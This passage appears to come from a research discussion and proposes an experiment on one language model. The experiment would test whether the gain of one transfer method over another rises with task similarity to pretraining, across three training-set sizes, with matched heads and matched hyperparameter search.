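The newer comparisons all use images, while the claim that the gain rises with similarity came from text. Researchers could test the claim directly by applying both methods to one language model on several target tasks whose similarity to pretraining they had set in advance, using a hundred, a thousand and a hundred thousand training examples for each task. Both methods would need the same choice of heads and an equally thorough search for settings. If the gain still rose with similarity at a hundred thousand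 examples, missing features could not be the main explanation for language models.
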